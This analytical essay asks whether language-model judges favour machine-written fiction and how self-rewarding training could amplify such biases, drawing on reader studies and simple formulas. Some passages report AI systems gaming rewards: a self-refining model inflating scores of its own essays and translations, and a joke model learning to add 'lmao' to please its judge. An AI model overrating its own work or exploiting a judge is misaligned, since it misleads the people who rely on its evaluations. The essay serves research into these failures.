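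The results may be mixed partly because a model's name and the phrase "your own" give the judge different information. A model may not know its own name, as GPT-5's explanation suggests, and a name also carries a reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised the scores of blog posts and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore looked biased toward itself and Gemini against itself, even though the judges may have shared the same view of the two brands.

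The second Queneau experiment could help separate these effects for literary text. Its correct labels named the model that wrote each machine version, so a model judging its own version was shown its own name. If judges penalized their own versions less than other judges did, that would suggest that they favor their own name. Reputation would be the better explanation if every judge treated a given name alike.

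## Could the machine-written text be better?

People without literary training tend to like machine-written poems and short stories at least as much as human ones, so a judge that favors machine text may simply share their taste. Readers trained in creative writing usually prefer human prose to a chatbot's, but this can change when the model is trained on a particular author's books. Model judges often agree with the untrained readers, and in some experiments they favor machine text more strongly than those readers do.

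### Ordinary readers often prefer machine text

The best-known evidence concerns poetry. In Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, people with no expertise in poetry read poems by famous English-language poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. eWeek reports that the researchers used five poems by each of ten poets. Readers judged correctly whether a human or ChatGPT wrote the poem in 46.6% of 16,340 guesses, slightly worse than chance, and they were more likely to think a poem was human-written if it was ChatGPT's. They also rated the machine poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* reports that readers also found the machine poems more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound.

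The poets included Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, so weak human writing can't explain the result. But famous poems can be difficult, and an imitation may be easier to enjoy on a single reading.

A Czech experiment also suggests that readers reward text they can easily understand. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut 16 published poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza of each, and compared these stanzas with the poets' own. The 126 readers were mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, and nobody saw both stanzas from the same poem.

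Readers gave the machine stanzas an average liking score of 2.0 and the human ones 1.4, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. The midpoint meant "I can't decide", so on average readers were neutral about the machine's stanzas and mildly disliked the poets'. The human stanzas from contemporary poems scored 1.61 for making sense, compared with 2.49 for the machine's. For nonsense poems, where sense matters less, the scores were nearly equal.

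GPT-4.5 also added rhyme to poems that had little or none. It wrote a rhyming continuation of a free-verse poem about two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum near a war memorial, and the researchers compare the result to clichéd romantic poetry. Someone who knew the whole poem might call the rhyme a failure, but a reader who saw only the new stanza could not know that it broke with the poem's form.

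Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran the largest recent experiment on stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that 1,682 people rated short stories for quality and for how engaging they were. Three of the six stories were by people and three were by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the machine stories higher, even though they gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. The study appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making*, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

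Weisberg suggests that the machine stories were clearer and easier to process. They usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer theirs from what the characters said and did. With so many readers, the averages for these six stories should be precise. But three stories of each kind are too few to show how machine and human stories compare in general, because one unusually good or bad story could account for much of the difference.

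Some evidence favors human writers. *AI-Written Stories Rated Lower Due to Bias, Not Quality*, a Neuroscience News article, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's stories were coherent and logical but drew readers in less than human stories did. Haoran Chu of the University of Florida, who has studied how people respond to machine-written stories, says in The Good Men Project that models are still worse than people at writing engaging stories.

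Still, these experiments are serious evidence in the judges' favor. Most people who read fiction have no degree in it. If they enjoy clear, regular writing that states its meaning outright, a judge that rewards such writing may correctly predict their response. A developer trying to please the general public could reasonably want such a judge.

### Why the math results don't settle the question

Tasks with checkable answers provide another argument for trusting judges. Chen and colleagues, who distinguished legitimate from harmful self-preference, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 for math, 0.71 for factual knowledge and 0.90 for code.

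Models that were better at solving problems also chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own, it was the correct one 95% to 97% of the time in math and 81% to 89% on the other tasks. If fiction worked the same way, the models that write best would also judge best, and they would usually be right to prefer their own stories.

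But these high percentages reflect how often the models' answers were right more than how well the models judged them. When the largest Qwen model's math answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the model still chose its own answer 86% of the time. If it always chose its own answer when that answer was right, then its answer must have been the right one in about 96% of the pairs for 97% of its self-preference to be warranted. A judge that always chose its own answer without reading either would also have been right about 96% of the time. This calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over seven rivals.

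A language-model judge that always picks its own output can appear to judge well if that output is better. We therefore need to know which text is better before we can assess the judge, and for fiction that is disputed.

The experiment also leaves out the comparisons most like fiction. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on pairs with one right and one wrong answer, partly because a judge choosing between two right answers might go by style. Choosing between two competent stories is more like choosing between two right answers. All the competing answers came from language models, so the results can't show whether judges are right to prefer machine text to human text.

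Chen and colleagues expect the patterns to persist in subjective tasks. They argue that self-preference comes from a model's design and training, which don't change with the task, and that many subjective tasks have checkable parts. A story has some, such as whether a character's name stays the same and whether the plot fits the prompt. Their argument is a good reason to expect self-preference in judgments of fiction, but not to expect it to be mostly warranted, because two stories can pass every such check and still differ greatly in quality.

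They advise choosing judges that perform well at the task they will judge. For fiction, someone would first have to find out which models write best. Human readers would need to judge this, because using a model judge would be circular.

### Two groups of readers, the same excerpts

The strongest evidence against the judges' preferences comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, in which trained and general readers assessed human and machine prose without knowing who had written it. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing, imitated 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works.

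The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and machine excerpts, choosing the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own excerpts. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in all.

The study reports the results as odds ratios, which can make preferences look stronger than they are. For writing quality, the trained readers' odds ratio for machine text was 0.13. This is the odds that a reader chose the machine excerpt divided by the odds that a reader chose the human one. With only two options, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so if p is the share of choices that went to the machine:

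odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a p of about 27%, so the trained readers chose the human excerpt almost three times as often as the machine one, not eight times. The table shows how often each group chose machine text. The figures for prompted text come from the formula, and those for fine-tuned text come from the study.

| Readers and question | Prompted machine text | Fine-tuned machine text |
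|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained readers, match to author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, match to author's style | 51% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, general readers usually judged the machine's text better written, while trained readers usually chose the human's. A judge that preferred the machine's text would therefore have agreed with most of the general readers' choices but not most of the trained readers'. With fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's text, so a judge that did the same would have agreed with both. When the researchers combined the two groups, readers chose the machine's text on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors.

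Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases under ordinary prompting, but preferred the machine text in 62% after fine-tuning. This should not count as a second, independent result, because the experiment appears to be largely the same one, with 28 MFA writers, 50 authors and three models. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% implied by the odds ratio, possibly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict on each pair instead of each reader's vote, which would make both preferences look stronger.

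The readers' explanations are the more useful addition. The 131 general readers in this version mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often praised writing that was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how imagery or sentence structure served the meaning. The general readers' reasons resemble Weisberg's explanation of why people preferred ChatGPT's stories.

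### Are the experts biased too?

Experts' preferences aren't automatically a better guide to quality. The trained readers had learned to write in the same kinds of programs as the human writers, so they may have favored prose that followed the conventions taught there, which would be a human version of the family premium. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation for their preferences, because they also preferred the fine-tuned machine excerpts to those by their fellow writers.

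The trained readers may also have recognized the chatbot style and marked the text down for that reason. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted machine excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers were less likely to choose those with high detector scores, while general readers' choices were much less closely related to the scores.

The researchers tested whether features of style, especially the density of clichés, explained this link. For the trained readers, these features accounted for only 16.4% of it. The rest could come from faults the researchers did not measure, or from a dislike of anything that sounds like a chatbot, which would make the experts' choices a less reliable guide to the quality of prompted text.

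The experts agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 on writing quality for prompted text. Agreement doesn't make the experts right, since people with the same training can share a prejudice. But the general readers agreed so little that their preferences are an unreliable standard for judging any single pair of texts.

### How priorities produce opposite verdicts

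*The Reader is the Metric* explains such disagreements by differences in what readers value. The researchers describe a reader's opinion of a story as a weighted sum:

value to the reader = sum of (weight of each feature × amount of that feature in the story)

Suppose readers judge stories on only two features, ease of reading and thematic variety, each scored out of 10. A machine story scores 8 and 4, and a human story 5 and 8. A reader who weights ease of reading at 0.7 and variety at 0.3 values the machine story at 6.8 and the human story at 5.9. A reader with the opposite weights values them at 5.2 and 7.1. The two readers would choose different stories even if they agreed about how easy and how varied each one was.

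To look for such patterns in real readers, the researchers combined five datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a statistical model that used the differences in these features between two stories to predict which one the reader would prefer. They grouped the readers by which features mattered most for the predictions, without using any information about expertise.

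The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and readability. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic variety, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. The texts that experts tended to favor usually had a less positive, more varied tone and looser links between neighboring sentences. Both groups gave about the same weight to how predictable the text was to a small Llama model.

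The next table shows how often readers preferred machine text in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Writing students | 12 models | 23.0% |
| Literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

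The machine's share falls as the readers become more expert, but the human writers also become more accomplished, so the table alone can't show which change matters more. The division of readers into two groups may also partly reflect differences between the datasets. If the human and machine stories in one dataset differ mainly in emotional tone, tone will predict their readers' preferences in a model, even if those readers are lay people.

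The MFA experiment is therefore better evidence that preferences depend on the reader. Both groups compared the same kinds of excerpts, by the same human and machine writers, but disagreed. The experiment doesn't show which features caused the disagreement, but the reasons readers gave fit the two profiles fairly well.

### Which readers do judges resemble?

Most of the direct evidence suggests that language-model judges resemble lay readers. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' study of five-sentence stories, the judges agreed with the lay readers rather than the experts. Readers in the Reddit study also tended to prefer the machine-written stories.

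Poetry provides some counterexamples. Gemini favored human poems, as the experts did, and Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o ranked magazine poems above amateur ones. But Gemini recognized many of the poems, and the other two were evidently shown the poets' names, so their choices may reflect knowledge of which poems are admired rather than an expert's taste.

Even if judges share lay readers' taste, they could weight features differently. In the two-feature example, a judge that gave ease of reading a weight of 0.9 would score the machine story 7.6 and the human story 5.3. It would choose the same story as the lay reader, but by 2.3 points instead of 0.9. Such a judge could favor a very simple story that the lay reader would find too thin.

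A judge that chooses machine text more often than lay readers do does not necessarily have different priorities, though. It may just apply the same taste more consistently. The general readers in the MFA experiment chose prompted machine text 57% of the time on quality, with a kappa of only 0.08. The variation between pairs in the share of readers who favor the machine is roughly:

variance = kappa × p × (1 − p) = 0.08 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.02

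That is a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If these shares follow a bell curve around 57%, then in about 70% of pairs most general readers would favor the machine excerpt. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would therefore pick the machine excerpt about 70% of the time, even though individual readers picked it only 57% of the time. A judge that picked it 90% of the time would be harder to explain this way.

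Average scores are a better test because random differences between readers largely cancel out. In the five-sentence stories, the judges' gap in creativity scores was about one and a half times the lay readers' gap, so the judges' greater consistency is not enough to explain it. The judges may have used more of the scale, which would widen every gap. That explanation fits the Reddit stories poorly, because the judge's scores were bunched near the top and its gap was still larger than the readers' on several qualities. On the available evidence, judges seem to favor machine-written text more strongly than lay readers do for some kinds of stories.

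The MFA experiment's excerpts, particularly the fine-tuned ones, would allow a better test, but no one seems to have published results from model judges on them. General readers chose machine text more often after fine-tuning, so a judge that shares their preferences should too. A judge that favors the usual chatbot style should choose machine text less often after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning removed most of what makes that style detectable. Chakrabarty and Dhillon have put their writing prompts, the readers' choices and the readers' reasons online, so the test should be fairly easy to run.

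### When experts are the intended readers

One can always defend a judge of fiction by saying that it shares the taste of ordinary readers, but that defense is much weaker for the scientific literature reviews in *LitReview Arena*, because their users are researchers. *LitReview Arena* recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers, matched them to topics they knew and asked them to compare unlabeled drafts. In the 904 comparisons between a machine draft and a human draft where these experts chose a winner on overall usefulness, they chose the machine draft only 208 times.

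When a Qwen model judged a sample of 500 comparisons, it disagreed with the experts mainly about the human drafts. The judge and the experts ranked the nine machine systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 based on the published ratings. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge ranked them eighth of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64. The paper reports 0.47, which doesn't match its published ratings.

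This is stronger evidence of machine-text preference than poor agreement alone. The judge distinguished better machine drafts from worse ones much as the experts did, so a general inability to assess literature reviews does not explain how it ranked the human drafts. The researchers suspect that it mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. The experts cared most about how a draft organized the field and whether it suggested worthwhile research. Their ratings of the systems on these two qualities correlated with overall usefulness at 0.99 and 0.96.

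A second model judge might not have revealed the problem. Qwen agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 75% of judgments about overall usefulness but matched the experts' verdicts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so a lack of common standards among them doesn't explain Qwen's errors.

Newer judges agreed more closely with the experts, but it is unclear how they ranked the human drafts. With a simple prompt, the correlation between the judge's ranking of the systems and the experts' was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge could reach 0.82 by ordering all nine machine systems exactly as the experts did and putting the human drafts sixth. A judge that agrees well with experts overall could therefore still seriously underrate human writing.

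## What happens when such a judge trains a writer?

In theory, even a slight preference for familiar text can come to dominate a model's writing if the model trains on its own verdicts, while a general preference for machine text may have no effect. In experiments where models repeatedly revised their own work, they increasingly overrated the results. These experiments only partly test the theory, because they changed the texts but not the models.

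### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the idea of a model that supplies its own training reward. Developers usually train a model on human preferences, or on the scores of a separate reward model that stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues wanted the judge to improve along with the writer, so they used one model, Llama 2 70B, for both roles. It first learned to answer requests from 3,200 human-written examples and to grade answers from another 1,630 examples. Each round of self-rewarding training then had four steps:

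1. The model writes four answers to a new prompt.
2. It scores each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the average counts.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the winning answers more likely relative to the losing ones while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

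The resulting model wrote and judged the answers for the next round. After one round, the model beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons, lost 11.7%, and tied the rest. After the second round, it won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so human readers might not have seen the same improvement.

The model became a better judge in that its scores agreed more closely with people's rankings of answers in a public chat dataset. But people wrote those answers, so we can't tell from this improvement how the model would compare human and machine text.

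The scoring instructions could themselves create a preference for machine style. To earn the fourth of five points, an answer had to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". That requirement makes sense for a chatbot's advice on fixing a bicycle, but it would reward the wrong voice in a short story narrated by a lighthouse keeper.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a later version by Wu and colleagues in which the model also evaluates its own judgments. This might catch careless verdicts, but it seems unlikely to reveal a bias in the model's taste, because the same taste shapes both the judgments and the evaluation of them.

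### Self-judgment in creative writing

Yuan and colleagues trained their model on general requests. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has since used a related method for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (dbreunig, 2025), Moonshot first trained K2 on public and in-house preference data to give it some ability to judge. K2 then answered a wide range of prompts, and another copy of K2 compared pairs of these answers using written rubrics.

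A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists creative writing among the subjective tasks on which K2 compared its own outputs. The rubrics favored clarity and conversational fluency and ruled out some habits, such as opening with praise. A rubric that favors clarity suits general readers, but it could easily miss what experts value, such as narrative voice.

K2's reception doesn't suggest that self-judgment ruined its fiction. In *Kimi K2*, the blogger thezvi called it plausibly the best model for creative writing and "refreshingly different". But this is one person's impression, and it compares K2 with other companies' models. Isolating the effect of self-judgment would require comparing K2's stories from before and after that training stage.

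*Writer-R1* (2026) gives a model even more control over the standard by having it write a rubric for each user's writing request, with a description of each score range. A judge then grades the response on every item, adding comments and suggestions, and the grades feed into the reward. Separate criteria for each request could suit fiction well, because a ghost story and a comic monologue need different qualities. But a model's preferences can now affect the reward twice, through the choice of criteria and through the grades.

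### Which biases cancel out?

What a bias does to the writer depends on which texts the judge compares. The following derivation is original rather than a published result, but it starts from a standard formula. Suppose training maximizes a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The best possible solution is then:

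new probability of a text = starting probability × exp(r/b) / Z

Z is the number that makes all the new probabilities add up to 1. The smaller b is, the further the reward can move the model from where it started. DPO is derived from this formula, and Yuan and colleagues set b to 0.1.

Suppose the judge adds the same bonus, c, to the reward of every machine-written text. If all the candidates are the model's own samples, the bonus multiplies every numerator and Z by exp(c/b), so the new probabilities don't change. A judge that overrates all machine fiction by the same amount, even a large one, could therefore train its writer as well as an unbiased judge would.

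The own-model and family premiums cancel for the same reason, but only when every candidate comes from the same model. The table shows what each bias would do, assuming the judge is the model being trained.

| Bias in the judge | Model's own samples only | Samples from several models | Human and machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bonus for all machine text | Cancels | Cancels | Favors machine text |
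| Own-model premium | Cancels | Favors its own text | Favors its own text |
| Family premium | Cancels | Favors relatives' text | Favors relatives' text |
| Bonus for familiar text | Favors familiar text | Favors familiar text | Favors familiar text |

The first three rows assume that a bonus is the same for every text it applies to, which is unlikely. A judge that doesn't know who wrote a story can judge it only by its words. Some of a model's stories will have more of the typical chatbot style than others, and a judge that favors this style will give those stories a larger bonus. A preference for machine text would therefore probably act at least partly like the bonus in the last row.

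### How a small preference could grow

Suppose a model writes two equally good types of story, one familiar and one unusual, each half the time. The judge adds 0.2 to the reward of the familiar type, and b is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a familiar story by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its share from 50% to 88%. A second round that starts from this model multiplies the odds by the same factor again, which raises the share to 98%.

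A bonus of 0.2 is smaller than it may sound. DPO assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often the judge picks the first text:

probability of picking the first text = 1 / (1 + exp(−difference in reward))

A difference of 0.2 means that the judge in the example picks the familiar story only 55% of the time when the two stories are equally good. The next table shows how the share of familiar stories would grow from 50% under judges with weaker or stronger preferences.

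| How often the judge picks the familiar story | Bonus | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Experiments on judges could easily miss preferences this small. The upper bound of about 5 points in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* is small enough to reassure someone ranking a few stories, but a preference within that bound could still cause a serious problem when training a writer over several rounds.

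The growth depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. If b were 1 instead of 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the familiar share only to 55% in the first round. The growth also depends on which model the penalty is measured against. If that is always the original model, then with b at 0.1 the share stays at 88% in every later round, as long as the bonus doesn't change.

Differences in quality can slow or stop the drift. If the unusual type is better and the judge gives it 0.3 more for quality, its net advantage is 0.1 and its share rises to 73% after one round. Without the familiarity bonus, its share would have risen to 95%. But if the judge gives it only 0.1 more for quality, the familiar type's share rises instead, to 73% after one round and 88% after two. Training would then make the model write the worse type of story more often, even though the judge scores the better type higher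 for quality.

### When the reward is familiarity itself

In the example, the bonus stays the same from round to round, but it could also grow as the model changes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which the reward for a text is its log-probability under the current model, so the judge rewards a text only for how likely the model is to write it.

Putting this reward into the formula with b = 1 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two story types that start at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. The new model then provides both the starting point and the reward for the next round, so the gap widens faster, to 84% and 16% and then to 96% and 4%. The same reward would also favor short stories, because every extra word lowers a text's total log-probability.

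Such sharpening can help when a question has one right answer and the model already gives that answer more often than any other. But a story prompt has many good answers, and making the most likely one even more likely removes the others without making that one any better.

Real training won't follow these numbers closely, because the formula describes the best solution and developers usually stop before reaching it. Yuan and colleagues, for example, ran only two rounds of DPO and chose when to stop by having Claude 2 compare successive versions. A model also can't adjust the probability of one type of story without affecting others.

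But the method of choosing pairs could speed up the drift. Yuan and colleagues trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, not on a random sample of verdicts. If two stories are otherwise tied and the judge reliably scores the familiar one slightly higher, that story wins every time. A consistent preference of a tenth of a point could then train the writer as strongly as a preference of two points.

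### Human stories in the training data

A flat bonus for machine text matters when the judge compares machine text with human text. Developers might have a model judge pick the best stories from a collection of both, then train a writer to imitate them. Suppose half the stories are machine-written and quality follows the same bell curve in both halves. If the judge adds half a standard deviation to the score of each machine story and keeps the top 10%, about 71% of the stories it keeps will be machine-written. A stricter filter makes the imbalance worse, with the share rising to about 80% if the judge keeps only the top 1%.

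Using a model instead of a person to judge pairs of human and machine texts could reverse what a writer learns from them. In the study by Laurito and colleagues, models strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, while people leaned the other way. A writer trained on the models' choices would learn to sound less like the human sellers, the opposite of what it would learn from the people's choices.

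A more immediate problem with some judges is that their scores give the writer nothing to learn from. The judge used by Tutone and colleagues gave every machine story full marks on six qualities. Because Yuan and colleagues' procedure drops ties, those stories could not have formed training pairs on those qualities. Asking the judge to choose between two stories, as Moonshot did, avoids ties, but then very slight differences decide the winner, and familiarity could be one of them.

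### Models that revise their own work

The best evidence that judges and writers can err together comes from self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own text. The model's weights stay the same, so nothing carries over to the next text. But the model's own judgment still guides its writing, as in self-rewarding training.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models through up to ten rounds of revision. The models translated four less widely used languages into English, wrote text that had to include about 30 given concepts, and did math. For translation, each model listed the errors in its own work and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined self-bias as this score minus an automatic estimate of quality based on a correct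 translation.

One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing healthy rats that had developed the disease, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still had this error. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

Self-bias grew in all the models. To check the automatic estimates, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba before and after ten rounds. The table shows the self-bias measured against the student's scores.

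| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations, though by an automatic measure they had become more fluent and easier to understand. These qualities seem to appeal to general readers of fiction too, but in a translation they can hide a wrong meaning.

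The procedure itself causes some of this growth. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Even a judge with no bias makes random errors, and a revision is more likely to pass this test when the error is in its favor. The judge would therefore overrate the accepted texts on average, and more so over several rounds.

Another test by Xu and colleagues is closer to self-rewarding training. Three open models each produced between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. With 32 candidates instead of one, self-bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 for Llama 2 7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral, and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek-MoE. Xu and colleagues conclude that the self-rewarding loop amplifies self-bias, but they did not train the models on the chosen translations.

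An unbiased judge would show a similar pattern. If its random errors vary as much as the candidates' true quality, it will overrate its favorite of four by about 0.73 standard deviations of quality, and its favorite of 32 by about 1.46. The test therefore shows that a judge overrates its pick by more when it chooses from more candidates, but not that the model's favoritism grows. This matters for training because random errors push the writer in different directions on different prompts and partly cancel out, while a preference for one style pushes it the same way every time.

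A separate test does suggest that the models favor their own style. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini rephrase 100 translations by an outside system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations below their estimated quality. After rephrasing, all three models' scores were higher relative to estimated quality, mainly because the rephrasing had made the translations worse while the models scored them as better.

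The models could revise well. When another system that had seen the correct translation pointed out their errors, their translations steadily improved. This suggests that their own judgment was limiting their revisions, at least in translation.

### Essays that improve only for the judge

Personal essays are closer to fiction. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 essays by college applicants and used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both judge and author. The judge scored each essay on grammar, depth, detail and style and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle ran five times. The researchers also hired 23 people who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each version using the same rubric, and no one saw two versions from the same series.

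GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and people's scores dropped at the last revision. Both sets of scores rose throughout only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, people saw no improvement after the first revision or thought the later versions were worse. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but people's ratings of its later revisions went up, so the harm was smaller.

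Pan and colleagues added a control that Xu and colleagues did not have. A second copy of the judge read each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 therefore overrated these essays when it had seen the conversation that produced them, not simply because it had written them.

The gap between the judge and the human raters seems to have depended more on whether the judge and the author saw the same conversation history than on how long that history was. The gap was statistically significant when both saw only one previous round, but not when one of them saw three rounds and the other saw only one.

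This is partly good news for self-rewarding training, where the judge normally reads each answer fresh. However, GPT-3.5 was not revising its essays to raise the second judge's scores. If it had been, it might have found different weaknesses to exploit. The researchers suspect that a judge and author based on the same model are prone to the same shortcuts, but they did not pair different models to test whether sharing a model caused the problem.

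### A taste for literary nonsense

A judge can be biased toward text that is neither plain nor predictable. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report, describes tests by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street who sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly strange versions by adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and had OpenAI's models rate their literary quality out of 10.

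The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense higher. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Letting the models reason before answering did not prevent this. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of it.

Text like this should be hard to predict, so a general preference for low perplexity can't easily explain the ratings. The models may instead be responding to words that often appear in ambitious prose, whether or not they make sense together. In the formula, a bonus for such words would work the same way as one for familiar stories. A writer trained on these ratings would probably drift toward ornate nonsense.

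Heilig warns that such tastes could pass from one model to the next when developers use the first to judge the second. He found the effect in several successive versions of GPT, which is consistent with his warning, but the versions probably share much of their training data, which could also explain it. He also noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar experiment, and he suspects that OpenAI had adapted the model to recognize them.

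The research has not yet been peer reviewed. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that it was unclear whether people are so different. Some human readers are also impressed by obscure writing, and Heilig's results would be easier to interpret if people had rated the same sentences. But human taste matters less here than in the debate about machine stories, because few people would want a writing model that produces more of these sentences, even if some readers would rate them highly.

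Writers can also learn much cruder tricks. *jokegen2-1t-rl* is a hobby project that trained a version of Kimi K2 to write jokes, with the small model Qwen3 8B as the judge. The rubric rewards qualities such as specificity and compression. Its creator also added a rule against signaling laughter because, according to the project's description, the model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" to every joke. The judge and the writer came from different developers, so using an unrelated judge does not by itself prevent this kind of exploitation.

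### Evidence from trained writers

Changing a model's weights could have different effects from revising a text. The preference-leakage experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that learning from a judge's verdicts moves a model's writing toward what the judge prefers, but far less than copying the judge's text does. The experiments used chat answers scored by model judges, so they can't show whether people would find the answers better or worse.

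The stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* allow a comparison of Zephyr's fiction before and after preference training, which used pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. The training barely changed how predictable the stories were to a model from the other family, but it made them about 0.19 nats per token more predictable to Zephyr's own trained model. That figure is probably too high, because the trained model wrote the later stories itself. Zephyr also wasn't judging its own samples, and one round of training on general requests is a mild test compared with repeated training on fiction.

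A drop in variety would not be enough to show that the model judge caused it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trace some of the narrowing of chatbots' writing to a preference for familiar text among the people whose choices train them. A writer trained on human verdicts might therefore lose variety too. To measure the effect of self-judgment, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model with the same prompts, one on its own verdicts and the other on readers' verdicts, and have new readers compare the stories after each round.

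## Which corrections reduce the preference?

Using judges from other model families can reduce the advantage a model's text gets when that model or a related one judges it. If all judges prefer machine text, that preference is harder to correct, because only a comparison with human readers can reveal it. No published test seems to show that any correction removes this shared preference when judging fiction without creating a new bias.

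| Correction | Own-model and family premiums | Machine-text preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel of judges | Diluted | Shared part remains |
| Panel without the writer's relatives | Mostly removed | Shared part remains |
| Both orders, matched length | Only position and length effects removed | Only position and length effects removed |
| Separate choice on each quality | Reduced in four judges | Untested |
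| Calibration on human and machine texts | Removable with enough ratings | Average gap removable |
| Training on readers' choices | Rarely tested | Depends on the training pairs |

### Mixed panels

Suppose a panel averages the choices of several judges, one of which wrote the machine text. In the two-way model, the panel's result is:

panel's share = overall mean + writer effect + average judge effect + premium / number of judges

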